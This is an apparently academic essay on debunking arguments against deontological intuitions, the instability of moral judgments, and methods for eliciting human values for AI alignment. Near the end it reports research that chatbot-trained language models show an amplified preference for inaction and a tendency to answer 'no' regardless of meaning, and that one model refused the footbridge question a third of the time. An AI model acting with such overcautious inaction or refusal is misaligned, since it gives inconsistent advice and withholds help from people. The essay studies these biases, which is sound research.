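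It is difficult to stop this argument from discrediting every moral belief. Sympathy helped our ancestors too, and they would have felt that their children's suffering mattered whether or not it did. Berker points out that Richard Joyce and Sharon Street draw much broader conclusions from evolution. Joyce concludes that all moral judgments are unjustified, and Street that all judgments of value would be if certain realist views of value were true. Both argue that moral beliefs could help people to reproduce without being true. Beliefs about the physical world seem different, since an ancestor who misjudged the distance to a cliff edge might not have survived to have children. In 2011, Kahane argued that evolutionary arguments against particular moral views tend to discredit moral beliefs more generally and would probably force us to revise our values radically.

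Singer tries to exempt impartial concern for everyone. He appeals to Sidgwick's principle that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than another's. Evolution favours caring about relatives and about people who reciprocate, so it doesn't easily explain a belief that strangers matter equally. Singer suggests that this belief is a rational intuition. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer later defended impartial benevolence at greater length on similar grounds.

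This is a good reason to doubt that natural selection directly produced the belief, but other influences could have produced it. Singer says that Christianity may have shaped people's intuitions about abortion and suicide, and it may also have taught them to care about strangers. He also cited Greene's response-time results as evidence that reason can overcome emotion, but those results have not held up.

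Even if impartiality is a rational insight, it doesn't imply that we should push the man. We also need to know what is good or bad for people, and evolution can easily explain why we think pain and death are bad. Kantians agree that the man and the five people on the track matter equally, but deny that this entitles anyone to kill him.

### Rules of thumb

Sunstein thinks deontology may be a moral heuristic, or rule of thumb, and compares it with the one behind a famous mistake about probability. People read that Linda is 31, studied philosophy and cares about discrimination. Most say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote that he knew the right answer, but a little voice in his head kept insisting that Linda couldn't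 just be a bank teller.

Ruth's refusal might persist in the same way. A rule against killing innocent people nearly always has good results, and on this view she may still feel bound by it in a rare case, such as the footbridge, where breaking it would be better.

We know that people are wrong about Linda because probability theory gives us an independent standard, but moral philosophers don't agree on a standard. If consequentialism is true, Ruth's rule fails in the footbridge case. But if people have a right not to be used to stop a trolley, we could just as well call counting lives the rule of thumb that fails there. Counting lives usually identifies the right act because we can usually save the larger number without violating anyone's rights.

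Sunstein accepts that psychology can't decide between these views. He says the research is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to show that deontology is a heuristic, and that we need a moral argument instead. The research can still give people a reason to re-examine intuitions that feel certain. And even if Ruth does use a shortcut, it may be reliable. Berker gives the example of adding up a number's digits to see whether the number is divisible by three, a shortcut that always works.

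### If the dual-process theory is false

| Argument | Does it need the dual-process theory? | What it would show if sound |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness affects our answers but doesn't matter morally | No, but it needs evidence about what affects answers | At least one of our answers to a pair of cases is wrong |
| Automatic responses are unreliable on unfamiliar problems | Yes, to favour utilitarian judgments | We should trust utilitarian judgments more on those problems |
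| Evolution would have given us these beliefs even if they were false | No | The beliefs lose support, possibly along with all our other moral beliefs |
| Deontological rules are heuristics for good consequences | No, but it needs consequentialism to be true | The rules usually give the right answer but sometimes fail |

Only the second argument uses the difference between automatic and deliberate thinking to favour utilitarian judgments, and the evidence against the dual-process theory weakens that argument most. The other arguments could succeed even if Ruth and Tom think in the same way, but they need moral premises that psychology can't supply. Claim 5 therefore remains unproven as a general claim about deontological intuitions.

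Ruth still has reason to consider the argument from closeness. If she would refuse to push the man but would drop him through a trapdoor, and can find no moral difference between the two, she should change one of her answers. She might decide that she ought to push him, or that she ought to leave the trapdoor shut.

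## How stable people's moral answers are

Ruth might change her answer about the footbridge because she has found an inconsistency in her views, or for no reason at all. To find out how firmly she holds her view, a researcher would have to ask her several times and vary the wording. Different causes of a changed answer would produce different patterns in her responses.

| Cause | Pattern in Ruth's answers |
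|---|---|
| Noise, such as a passing mood or a misread sentence | She switches back and forth even when the wording stays the same |
| Sensitivity to irrelevant wording | She gives one answer whenever she reads one version and the opposite answer whenever she reads the other |
| A real change of mind | She switches once and keeps her new answer, whichever version she reads |

Steady answers don't prove that she has a settled view, since she may just remember what she said last time.

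### Asking again a week later

Helzer and colleagues (2017) asked people yes-or-no questions about five sacrificial dilemmas, then asked some of them again at least eight days later. People's average answers on the two occasions correlated at 0.66, which the researchers took as a sign of high consistency.

Many individual answers can change even when the average looks stable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas. They asked again about a week later, with the characters' names changed so that people would be less likely to remember the stories. People answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not". The correlation between the two ratings of a single dilemma also averaged 0.66, but 49% of the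 ratings changed and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points. The share of answers that reversed ranged from 8% in the organ-transplant case to 20% in the least stable case, and was 10% in the footbridge case.

Just over half the participants reversed at least one answer, and most of those reversed only one or two, so a few erratic people did not cause most of the reversals. Answers to sacrificial dilemmas don't seem unusually unstable. When other researchers repeated a questionnaire about general moral statements, the correlations between rounds ranged from 0.46 to 0.82.

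Suppose that everyone has a fixed view of each dilemma but gives the wrong answer by accident with probability e. Two answers then differ if exactly one of them is an accident:

P(answers differ) = 2e(1 − e)

For this to equal 14%, e must be about 8%. In that case, half of the people who switched between the first two occasions should switch back on a third, and about 8% of the others should switch for the first time. If people had really changed their minds, those who had switched should be no more likely than the others to switch on the third occasion.

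Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had 241 of the participants answer a third time. The odds of a reversal were about five times as high for people who had already reversed their answer to that dilemma. That looks much more like noise than like changes of mind, though some of the changes may have been lasting. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. People can be wrong about why they changed an answer, so the pattern over three weeks is better evidence than what they said.

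### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared repeatedly among dozens of others, and the patients sometimes swapped sides of the screen. In one pair, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years, had one elderly dependant, was underweight and could work 20 hours a week after the transplant. Patient B would gain 20 years of life, had waited three years, had no elderly dependants, was obese and could work 40 hours a week. Participants chose Patient A 53% of the time.

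In the larger of their two studies, 52 people answered enough questions for the researchers to analyse. When one patient had a clear advantage, people made their usual choice more than 99% of the time. For three controversial pairs, they did so between 86% and 88% of the time. The researchers compared each choice with the person's most common one, which gives a higher rate of agreement than comparing two of the person's answers would. From the averages and the spread between people, I estimate that a person asked the same controversial question twice would answer differently about a fifth of the time.

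People's answers were probably unstable because the choices were close. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature of the patients, using a model of the same form as Baron and Gürçay's. In this model, a person chooses Patient A 95% of the time if A's total score is 3 points ahead of Patient B's, but only 62% of the time if A is ahead by 0.5. As the model predicts, people were less stable when their own weights put the patients close together. Across the controversial pairs, the correlation between stability and the size of the gap was 0.43. Haste does not explain the instability, because people took longer over their unusual choices than over their usual ones.

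Someone who thinks two patients have equally good claims may pick either one on different days without changing her values. This is harmless in a survey, but a hospital that treated her choice on one day as her considered view could give a kidney to the wrong patient.

Instability also affects the models that researchers build from people's choices. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed about 80% of the time, only slightly more than models of two different people, which agreed about 73% of the time.

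That comparison is probably misleading, because the researchers trained each model on all of a person's sessions when comparing different people, but on only one session when comparing a person with herself. Models trained on less data differ more, even if the person is consistent. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions still matched only 89% of the time. Roughly half of the disagreement within real people may therefore come from the modelling.

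A more serious problem is that close choices are both the least stable and the most informative. Almost everyone would give a kidney to a patient who would gain 20 years of life rather than to an otherwise similar patient who would gain five, so we learn little from this choice about how a person weighs competing considerations. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's kidney choices repeatedly over time, so that fleeting judgments have less influence.

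### Lives saved and lives lost

In these studies, answers changed although the wording stayed almost the same, whereas research on framing changes the wording and keeps the facts the same. The best-known example is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. When Tversky and Kahneman described the results as lives saved, 72% of people favoured the certain programme. When they described the same results as deaths, with 400 people certain to die under that programme, only 22% favoured it.

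*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants. The average effect was a *d* of 0.50 in experiments that showed each version to a different group. There were clear signs that small studies with weak effects were missing from the published results, and a standard correction reduced the estimate to 0.22. If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, a *d* of 0.50 means that about 61% choose an option under one description and 39% under the other. With a *d* of 0.22, the figures are about 55% and 45%.

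Even the lower estimate is larger than the average effect of incidental disgust or of interfering with deliberation. But most of the results came from the disease problem or variations on it, so they are weaker evidence about other moral questions. Most experiments also gave each person only one version, so they can't show whether a few people are highly sensitive to wording or many are slightly sensitive.

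Some philosophers and psychologists reply that the descriptions aren't equivalent. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make choosing that programme sensible. This could explain some of the effect, but researchers would have to check it case by case. Irrelevant influences other than wording also affect people's answers. People defend opinions they never held after a choice-blindness trick, and the order of cases sways even philosophers.

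### What people say they would do

People's moral answers could be stable and still be a poor guide to what they do. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) compared what students said they would do in a dilemma with what other students did when they faced it. Each student in the real version saw a cage of five mice and a cage with one, both connected to a shock machine. After 20 seconds, the five would get a painful but nonlethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the one. The students didn't know that the machine never delivered any shocks. Of the 83 students who only imagined this situation, 34% said they would leave the five to be shocked, but 16% of the 192 who faced it did so.

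If a real victim triggered a stronger emotional reaction, more students should have refused to press the button in the real version. But pressing a button resembles flipping a switch more than pushing a man, so Greene's theory would not predict much of a reaction. Students were also, on average, 55% sure that no shock would come. Leaving out the 12 who were certain of this did not change the results, but people who half suspect a trick may still act differently from people who don't.

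The students had also judged ten ordinary hypothetical dilemmas. Those who rated the sacrifices in these dilemmas as more appropriate were more likely to say they would press the button in the imagined mouse case, but not significantly more likely to press it in the real one. The researchers drew the stronger conclusion that answers to hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

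Their figures don't establish that. Each extra point on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.14 in the imagined case and 1.35 in the real one. The 95% confidence interval for the real case, which I calculated from the reported statistics, runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, so the link could be just as strong in the real case. Students also judged the imagined mouse case straight after the ten dilemmas but faced the real one a week or two later, and answers to dilemmas change over a week even when the dilemmas are all hypothetical.

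Plunkett and Greene (2019) agreed that hypothetical judgments can't replace the study of real decisions. But in a passage that Quinlan and Cohen quote, they noted that most trolley studies ask people for a single judgment comparing the two options. The students had instead rated each option separately, and the main analysis used only their ratings of the sacrifice. Suppose one student rates the sacrifice 4 out of 5 and refusing 5, while another rates them 3 and 1. The analysis would count the first student as more utilitarian, although the second is surely more likely to press the button.

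Hypothetical answers have predicted behaviour to some extent in later experiments with real consequences. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), 794 people decided whether to let two people receive real, painful electric shocks or give a shock to a third person instead. Answers to traditional dilemmas predicted these decisions moderately well.

Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched. This would have looked like instability in the test–retest studies, but a different answer is a sign of noise only if nothing relevant has changed. Here, someone had already received a shock before the second choice, and most of those who switched wanted to share the pain out fairly.

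In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), Dickinson asked 301 people to decide which of other participants' $1 bonuses an imaginary trolley would destroy. All of them had answered hypothetical trolley questions four or five years earlier. Those who had consistently minimised deaths in their earlier answers were 13 percentage points more likely to minimise the lost bonuses. However, many of the cases had nothing on one of the tracks, so they involved no sacrifice. In cases with something to lose on both tracks, the difference fell to 7 points and could be due to chance. The study also involved only a very mild harm, the loss of a dollar.

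Hypothetical answers therefore contain some information about conduct, but probably not enough to predict what a particular person will do, partly because a single real decision can be noisy too.

### What people say about how they decided

If a researcher can't tell much from one answer about why Ruth gave it, they could ask her. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026) developed 12 questions for this purpose in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*. After making a decision, people rate from 0 to 100 how far they relied on intuition, deliberation, rules and consequences. One question asks how far they trusted their gut feeling, and another asks how important it was that their action would not violate any rules.

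How much people said they relied on rules was independent of how much they said they relied on costs and benefits. Their reported reliance on intuition was likewise independent of their reported reliance on deliberation. The same person could therefore give high ratings to all four.

But the ratings record what people believe about their decisions. The shoppers who chose the stockings on the right would have wrongly given position a rating of zero. Two of the scales also overlap, because one deliberation question is about whether people considered the anticipated consequences and one consequences question is about whether they based their choice on them. If people who report more deliberation also report caring more about consequences, some of that link may come from the wording, so it would be weak evidence for claim 2, that utilitarian judgments need deliberation.

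Interviews let people describe their decisions in their own words. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people about kidney allocation and uses their answers to outline how people compare two patients. A person might explain that she ignores a patient's drinking because she regards addiction as an illness, which a researcher could hardly guess from a few choices. Her explanation could still be a rationalisation. The researcher could check by giving her pairs of patients who differ only in how much they drink. If she keeps choosing the one who drinks less, drinking does affect her choices.

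### Whether outcome-based answers are steadier

Between one in seven and one in five answers to hard questions may change within a couple of weeks, while answers to easy ones hardly change. The evidence doesn't suggest that deontological answers are the unstable ones, so it doesn't support claim 5, that deontological intuitions deserve less trust. When Ruth says "don't push" one week and "push" the next, she has given one answer of each kind, and the switch is a reason to doubt both.

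Many of the unstable answers also have little to do with rules against harm. In the disease problem, people choose between two programmes with the same expected number of deaths, and neither requires anyone to kill. The controversial kidney choices mostly involve weighing benefits such as years of life against claims such as time spent waiting.

One answer to a particular dilemma can still be less stable than the other. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people say a surgeon must not kill a patient for his organs, and that four people switch in each direction over the next week. About 4% of those who said no have changed their answer, compared with 40% of those who said yes. A pollster who asks this question once should therefore trust a "yes" less, but only because it is the rarer answer. If most people approved of the killing, a "no" would be less reliable.

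## Eliciting values from people who have both intuitions and reasons

Suppose Ruth has told a researcher that she would flip the switch in both the switch case and the loop case, but would not push the man off the footbridge. The researcher wants to know what she values, and at least three explanations fit her answers:

- **Distorted concern for outcomes:** she cares only about how many people live, but the thought of pushing sets off an alarm that biases her judgment.
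- **Objection to force:** she cares about how many people live, and she also objects to using bodily force on someone.
- **Rule about harm:** she thinks people may turn a danger towards someone, but may not move someone into danger.

### The man above the trapdoor

Now suppose the man is standing on a trapdoor, and Ruth can drop him into the trolley's path by pulling a lever.

| Explanation | Would she push him? | Would she pull the lever? | What her values favour on the footbridge |
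|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted concern for outcomes | No | Yes | Pushing him |
| Objection to force | No | Yes | Leaving him alone |
| Rule about harm | No | No | Leaving him alone |

If she refuses to pull the lever, only the rule about harm fits her choice. If she pulls it, the researcher can discard that rule, but the two remaining explanations imply different conclusions about what someone acting on her behalf should do on the footbridge.

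Average ratings suggest that force is only part of the explanation. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) asked people to rate the moral acceptability of such acts on a nine-point scale. Pushing the man by hand averaged 3.9, dropping him through a trapdoor about 5.1, and flipping the switch in the loop case 5.9. All three acts use a person's body to stop the trolley. Removing the force closes about 60% of the gap between pushing and the loop case. The researchers suggested that the rest arises because dropping a man onto the tracks is an extra intentional harm, an idea close to the rule about moving people into danger. In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, Greene (2016) accepted that his theory doesn't explain why people judge the loop and trapdoor cases differently.

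The loop ratings came from a separate experiment, and each participant judged only one case. The averages therefore can't show whether most people respond to both force and a rule, or some people respond to one and some to the other. To find out whether Ruth responds to force, the rule or both, the researcher has to ask her.

### Why more answers would not settle it

Suppose she pulls the lever. The researcher could describe all four of her answers with one formula:

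score for acting = lives saved − lives lost − 10 × force

Force is 1 if she has to push someone and 0 if she doesn't, and she acts if the score is above zero. The switch, loop and trapdoor cases each score 5 − 1 = 4, so she acts. The footbridge case scores 4 − 10 = −6, so she refuses. If pushing would save twelve people, the score would be 1, and she would push.

If her concern for outcomes is distorted, she values only the lives, and the force term is an error. If she objects to force, the whole formula describes her values. Both explanations use the same formula, so they predict the same answer to every dilemma of this kind, and the researcher can't distinguish them by asking about more.

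Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this result. They described a person by a reward function R, which represents what she values, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions and includes all her biases. Together these produce her behaviour, π:

p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any set of values, some planner would produce that behaviour from those values, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the values are. So even an observer who knew exactly what Ruth would do in every situation could not rule out any set of values. Talking is behaviour too, so her explanations don't help unless the observer assumes they are evidence of what she values.

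Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate an explanation, and found that some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- Ruth values nothing and simply behaves as she does.
- She values behaving exactly as she does, and never makes a mistake.
- She hates behaving as she does, and always picks the option she values least.

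Any sensible explanation of someone's behaviour has an opposite that is about as simple. Ruth's choices could come from wanting people to live and usually choosing well, or from wanting them to die and usually choosing badly. The researchers argued, but did not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine.

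We can still sometimes know what people want. When a chess player loses, we don't conclude that she wanted to lose, because we share assumptions about what players want and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that we can't get them from observation alone. People agree on such assumptions much more about chess than about the footbridge, where Tom and Ruth may each think the other is making a mistake.

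### Treating rule-based answers as mistakes

Greene's view would supply the missing assumption if it were true. If deontological judgments came from an alarm that responds to things that don't matter, and utilitarian judgments came from reasoning, the researcher could treat the force term as an error. She would record Ruth as caring only about lives and could correct other people's deontological answers the same way.

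The case for doing this is strongest for physical force. Greene imagines a friend phoning from the trolley tracks to ask what to do. Nobody would reply that it depends on whether the friend has to push someone or can use a switch. If Ruth agrees that this difference shouldn't matter, the researcher has good reason to call its influence on her judgment a bias.

But this doesn't justify correcting every deontological answer. About four in ten people rejected dropping the man through the trapdoor, which involves no personal force, so an aversion to personal force can't explain their answer.

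On the opposing view, deontological answers are part of what people value. People often care about how something happens as well as how it turns out. A daughter may want to nurse her dying father herself, even if a professional would do it better, and it would be odd to correct her answer just because it came from a feeling. Ruth may care about not killing anyone with her own hands, and may still care after reading about the trapdoor experiments.

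What Ruth values is also a different question from what is right. Suppose Greene found a sound argument that Ruth ought to push the man. A pollster who recorded her as favouring the push before the argument persuaded her would be reporting Greene's values instead of hers. The debunking arguments might give her a reason to change her mind, but they aren't evidence that she has changed it.

This view also goes too far if it is taken to mean that everything that influences an answer is a value. The order of the questions can influence Ruth's answers, but it isn't one of her values. A method of learning people's values therefore needs some way to separate the influences they would stand by from those they would disown.

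### Choices, rules and reasons

Researchers and AI developers collect several kinds of evidence about values, and what each kind misses depends partly on whether people's stated reasons are rationalisations.

| What the method collects | What it loses if people's reasons are rationalisations | What it loses if their reasons are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between two options | Little, though it still can't separate values from biases | Explanations that would help predict answers to new cases |
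| Rules people endorse | Accuracy, because the rules may not guide anyone's judgments | Exceptions and priorities that short rules leave out |
| Values people describe in interviews | Accuracy, because people may adopt explanations that merely sound good | Values that people can't put into words |
| Judgments people have revised | Sound intuitions that people give up to fit an invented principle | Relatively little, though the starting point may still affect the result |

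Awad and colleagues collected their trolley answers through the Moral Machine, a website that relied mainly on choices. It showed visitors two outcomes of an unavoidable crash and asked what a self-driving car should do.

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use choices in a similar way. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People, usually paid workers, compare possible answers from a model. The developers train a second model to score answers in line with those comparisons, then use the scores to train the first. A common formula for the scoring is:

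P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This has the same form as Baron and Gürçay's model of dilemma answers. It allows for random mistakes but treats any consistent preference as a real difference in quality. If the workers consistently prefer advice to do nothing, perhaps because it feels safer, that advice will score higher even if it is no better. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that assuming random error can't deal with systematic biases like this.

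A single score also hides disagreement. If half the workers answer like Ruth and half like Tom, the average may suit neither group. *Justice After Identity* (2026) makes this objection to AI systems that give one moderate answer where people's judgments form several clusters. Some test developers have started to address this problem, and *Position* (2026) describes benchmarks that check whether models reproduce the range of people's moral opinions.

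Other methods collect rules from people. In 2023, researchers let members of the public propose and vote on principles for a language model. Klingefjord and colleagues found that the statements with broad support included "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". Ruth and Tom could both vote for the first statement and still disagree about the right thing to do in each dilemma.

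For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. Participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't. In follow-up work, OpenAI described how participants ranked possible answers, then rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also add their own criteria. This design is promising because it collects choices and reasons from the same people. Researchers could test whether the criteria a person endorses for one question predict how she ranks answers to another, although in its write-up OpenAI focused on the criteria and left the rankings aside.

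More than a dozen outside experts, including a judge and a Vatican official, reviewed the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One of them, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that the company doesn't present the document as flowing "from the governed". Expert reviewers can spot bad rules, but they can't show what the public values. Anthropic also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Many wanted more time for life outside work. This reveals little about which moral rules they accept, and people who use Claude may differ from people who don't.

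*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes giving the public more power through a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would study AI for three months and then choose three constitutions. Companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models to follow one of the three. The council would know much more than people who answer a survey, but its members would still choose between written rules. Since most people can't explain why they judge intended harm worse than foreseen harm, rules that people can state may leave out some of what they care about.

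Klingefjord and colleagues tried to collect values, which are more specific than rules. They define values as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding criteria that are only a means to something else. If you are choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you want it to be open and to allow an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects what you value.

Their method has three steps:

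1. A chatbot interviews people about how an AI should respond to a difficult message, such as a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion.
2. It turns each person's answers into a "values card". One card might be about helping the girl find people with more life experience who can give her perspective.
3. People compare pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. The results form a "moral graph", which could guide the training of a model.

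In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive messages, 89% felt well represented. About as many thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had labelled these people experts.

These results show that people accepted the process, but they are weaker evidence that the cards describe what influences people's choices. Like McHugh and colleagues' imaginary swimmer, Ruth might endorse a value that a chatbot words well, even though that value did not influence her answer. Researchers could test this by checking whether her cards predict her choices between new answers.

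### Judgments after reflection

The philosopher John Rawls described a method called reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her judgments about cases, her general principles and her background beliefs, any of which may change, until they fit together. Ruth might start with the principle that nobody may use another person as a tool, notice that it forbids flipping the switch in the loop case, and revise either the principle or her judgment about the case. *Justice After Identity* suggests that language models could help people do this by pointing out inconsistent judgments and suggesting counterexamples.

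Reflective equilibrium suits people who have both intuitions and reasons, but it doesn't settle which of her answers Ruth should change, or whether she should keep them both and accept that force matters. Her decision might depend on which case she considered first, since the order of cases affects even philosophers' judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann mention reflective equilibrium as one of several suggested ways to find out what people value, and they consider all of them underdefined and disputed.

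Rawls wanted people to set aside judgments they make when they are upset or frightened. If Ruth's dread is ordinary fear, this would exclude her refusal to push. If the dread is how she recognises a serious wrong, excluding it would discard the evidence she most needs. Greene wants people to use psychology to decide such questions, and calls the result a "double-wide reflective equilibrium". Ruth can learn from psychology that force influenced her judgment, but she still has to decide whether it should.

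In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed leaving the reflection to a future AI far more capable than people. Its goal, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, would be to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together, and to act on those wishes where they agreed.

To predict what a better-informed Ruth would want, the AI would have to know which changes would correct her mistakes and which would replace her values. The better-informed Ruth would push the man if her aversion to force is a bias, but would still refuse if it is a value. The AI would therefore need to separate biases from values before it could start, which is the problem the method was supposed to help with.

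Yudkowsky's proposal makes a normative assumption that could help, because it gives weight to the kind of person Ruth wishes she were. She may wish she never felt squeamish about saving lives, or that she could never push a man to his death. But if she invented that ideal to explain her answer to a survey question, the AI would be extrapolating from a rationalisation. The requirement that people's wishes agree offers some protection, since the AI wouldn't impose Ruth's view on Tom if they still disagreed after that reflection, but it would leave their disagreement unresolved.

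### What language models pick up

Language models can reproduce people's moral answers without the experiences that may have shaped those answers. *A moral Turing test* reports that two versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, responded differently to personal and impersonal dilemmas, as people do. The models had never been scolded for pushing a playmate, so they presumably learned the pattern from text. A developer who regards the aversion to pushing as a human bias can't assume that a model is free of it.

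Models can also have stronger biases than people. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans and found that the models favoured inaction more than people did in moral dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this happened whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so respect for rules can't explain it.

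A second experiment, with 474 people, showed that most of the models also tended to answer "no" regardless of what "no" meant, while people did not. A model could therefore reverse its advice when the researchers reworded the question. Both biases appeared again with everyday problems adapted from Reddit.

Cheung and colleagues then looked for the source of these biases by comparing three versions of one model, Llama 3.1. The version that developers had trained further for use as a chatbot showed both biases. The version without that training did not, and neither did one that researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. This suggests the biases came from the attempt to make the model behave well, not simply from the text it had learned from. But the comparison covers only one family of models and doesn't show which part of the chatbot training was responsible.

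Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, studied the preference for inaction with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend can put a badly injured deer out of its misery:

- The friend is waiting for your instruction. Will you have your friend kill the deer?
- The friend is about to kill the deer. Will you stop your friend?

Someone who thinks the deer should die should answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and someone who thinks it should live should give the opposite answers. Answering no to both leaves the deer alive in the first case and dead in the second, which the researchers counted as omission bias. The table shows how often this occurred in three families of models.

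| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 | 49% | 11% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27% | 17% |

These rates are higher than they would be for typical questions, because the researchers selected scenarios that divided a panel of model-generated philosophers. Across the eight models, the average rate was about 30% for the selected scenarios and 12% for a sample of the others. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures may not apply to the strongest models.

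Prompts that encouraged the models to consider moral principles before answering made them more consistent and reduced omission bias. But less omission bias isn't always an improvement. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash showed it in only 6% of pairs and answered yes to both questions in 23%, and answering yes to both is just as inconsistent as omission bias.

Even the word "bias" involves a normative assumption here. A person who answers no to both questions about the deer may believe that the decision belongs to her friend. That would be a value about interfering with other people rather than about the deer. The paired questions show that her answers don't express a settled view about what should happen to the deer, but they can't show that she has made a mistake.

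Models that reason before answering may give quite different moral advice from models that don't. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put the trolley and footbridge questions to two OpenAI models 1,000 times each. GPT-4o answered yes to pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and never answered yes to pushing the man. The reasoning model o1-mini answered yes to pulling the lever 99.2% of the time and to pushing the man 40.1% of the time. These results seem to fit Greene's theory that more reasoning leads to more utilitarian answers, but the two models differ in other ways, and o1-mini refused to answer the footbridge question a third of the time.

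Such percentages can also depend on trivial details. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave several models choices like those on the Moral Machine website. The models' preferences, such as saving more lives, broadly matched people's but seemed more rigid. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) then showed that models' answers to moral questions can change when researchers relabel "Case 1" and "Case 2" "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold up.

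### Asking better questions

The same precautions help with people. A researcher who wants to learn Ruth's values could start by changing one feature of the footbridge case at a time, asking her to judge versions in which the man is pushed by hand, pushed with a pole or dropped through a trapdoor. The researcher could also ask her paired questions like those about the deer. If her answer changes with a feature that she thinks should matter, the researcher has probably found a value, but if it changes with the wording, probably a bias.

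The researcher should also repeat some of the questions on at least two later occasions, since people reverse a noticeable share of their answers to hard dilemmas within weeks. A difference between Ruth's answers about the pole and the trapdoor means little if her answers about the pole alone vary just as much.

Asking for reasons is worthwhile even though some will be rationalisations, as long as the researcher tests them. Suppose Ruth says that nobody may use another person as a tool. Before asking her about twelve new cases, the researcher writes down the answers predicted by this principle and by an aversion to personal force. If the principle correctly predicts seven of her answers and the aversion predicts eleven, the principle is a poor guide to her judgments, however sincerely she holds it. If the results are reversed, the researcher can use the principle to predict her next answers,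 even if she invented it after her first one.

It also matters when the researcher asks people for their reasons. In the experiments that Kara-Yakoubian described, thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms. If the researcher always asks for reasons first, she may record more deontological answers than people would otherwise give. She could ask half the participants for their reasons before they judge and half afterwards, then compare the groups.

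The researcher cannot tell from any of this whether Ruth's aversion to force is a value or a bias. To find out, the researcher has to show Ruth the pattern and ask, "You would pull the lever but you wouldn't push him. Should that difference matter?" This method assumes that people have some authority over which of their own reactions count as mistakes. Many people would accept that assumption more readily than one that dismisses deontological answers in advance. The researcher should ask the question neutrally and repeat it later, because people can be talked into defending views they never held.

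If Ruth says that force matters to her, the researcher can record it as a value. If she says it doesn't, she can choose which of her two answers to change. If she doesn't know, the researcher should record both answers and her uncertainty, and anyone who wants to act for her in a case that involves force should ask her first.
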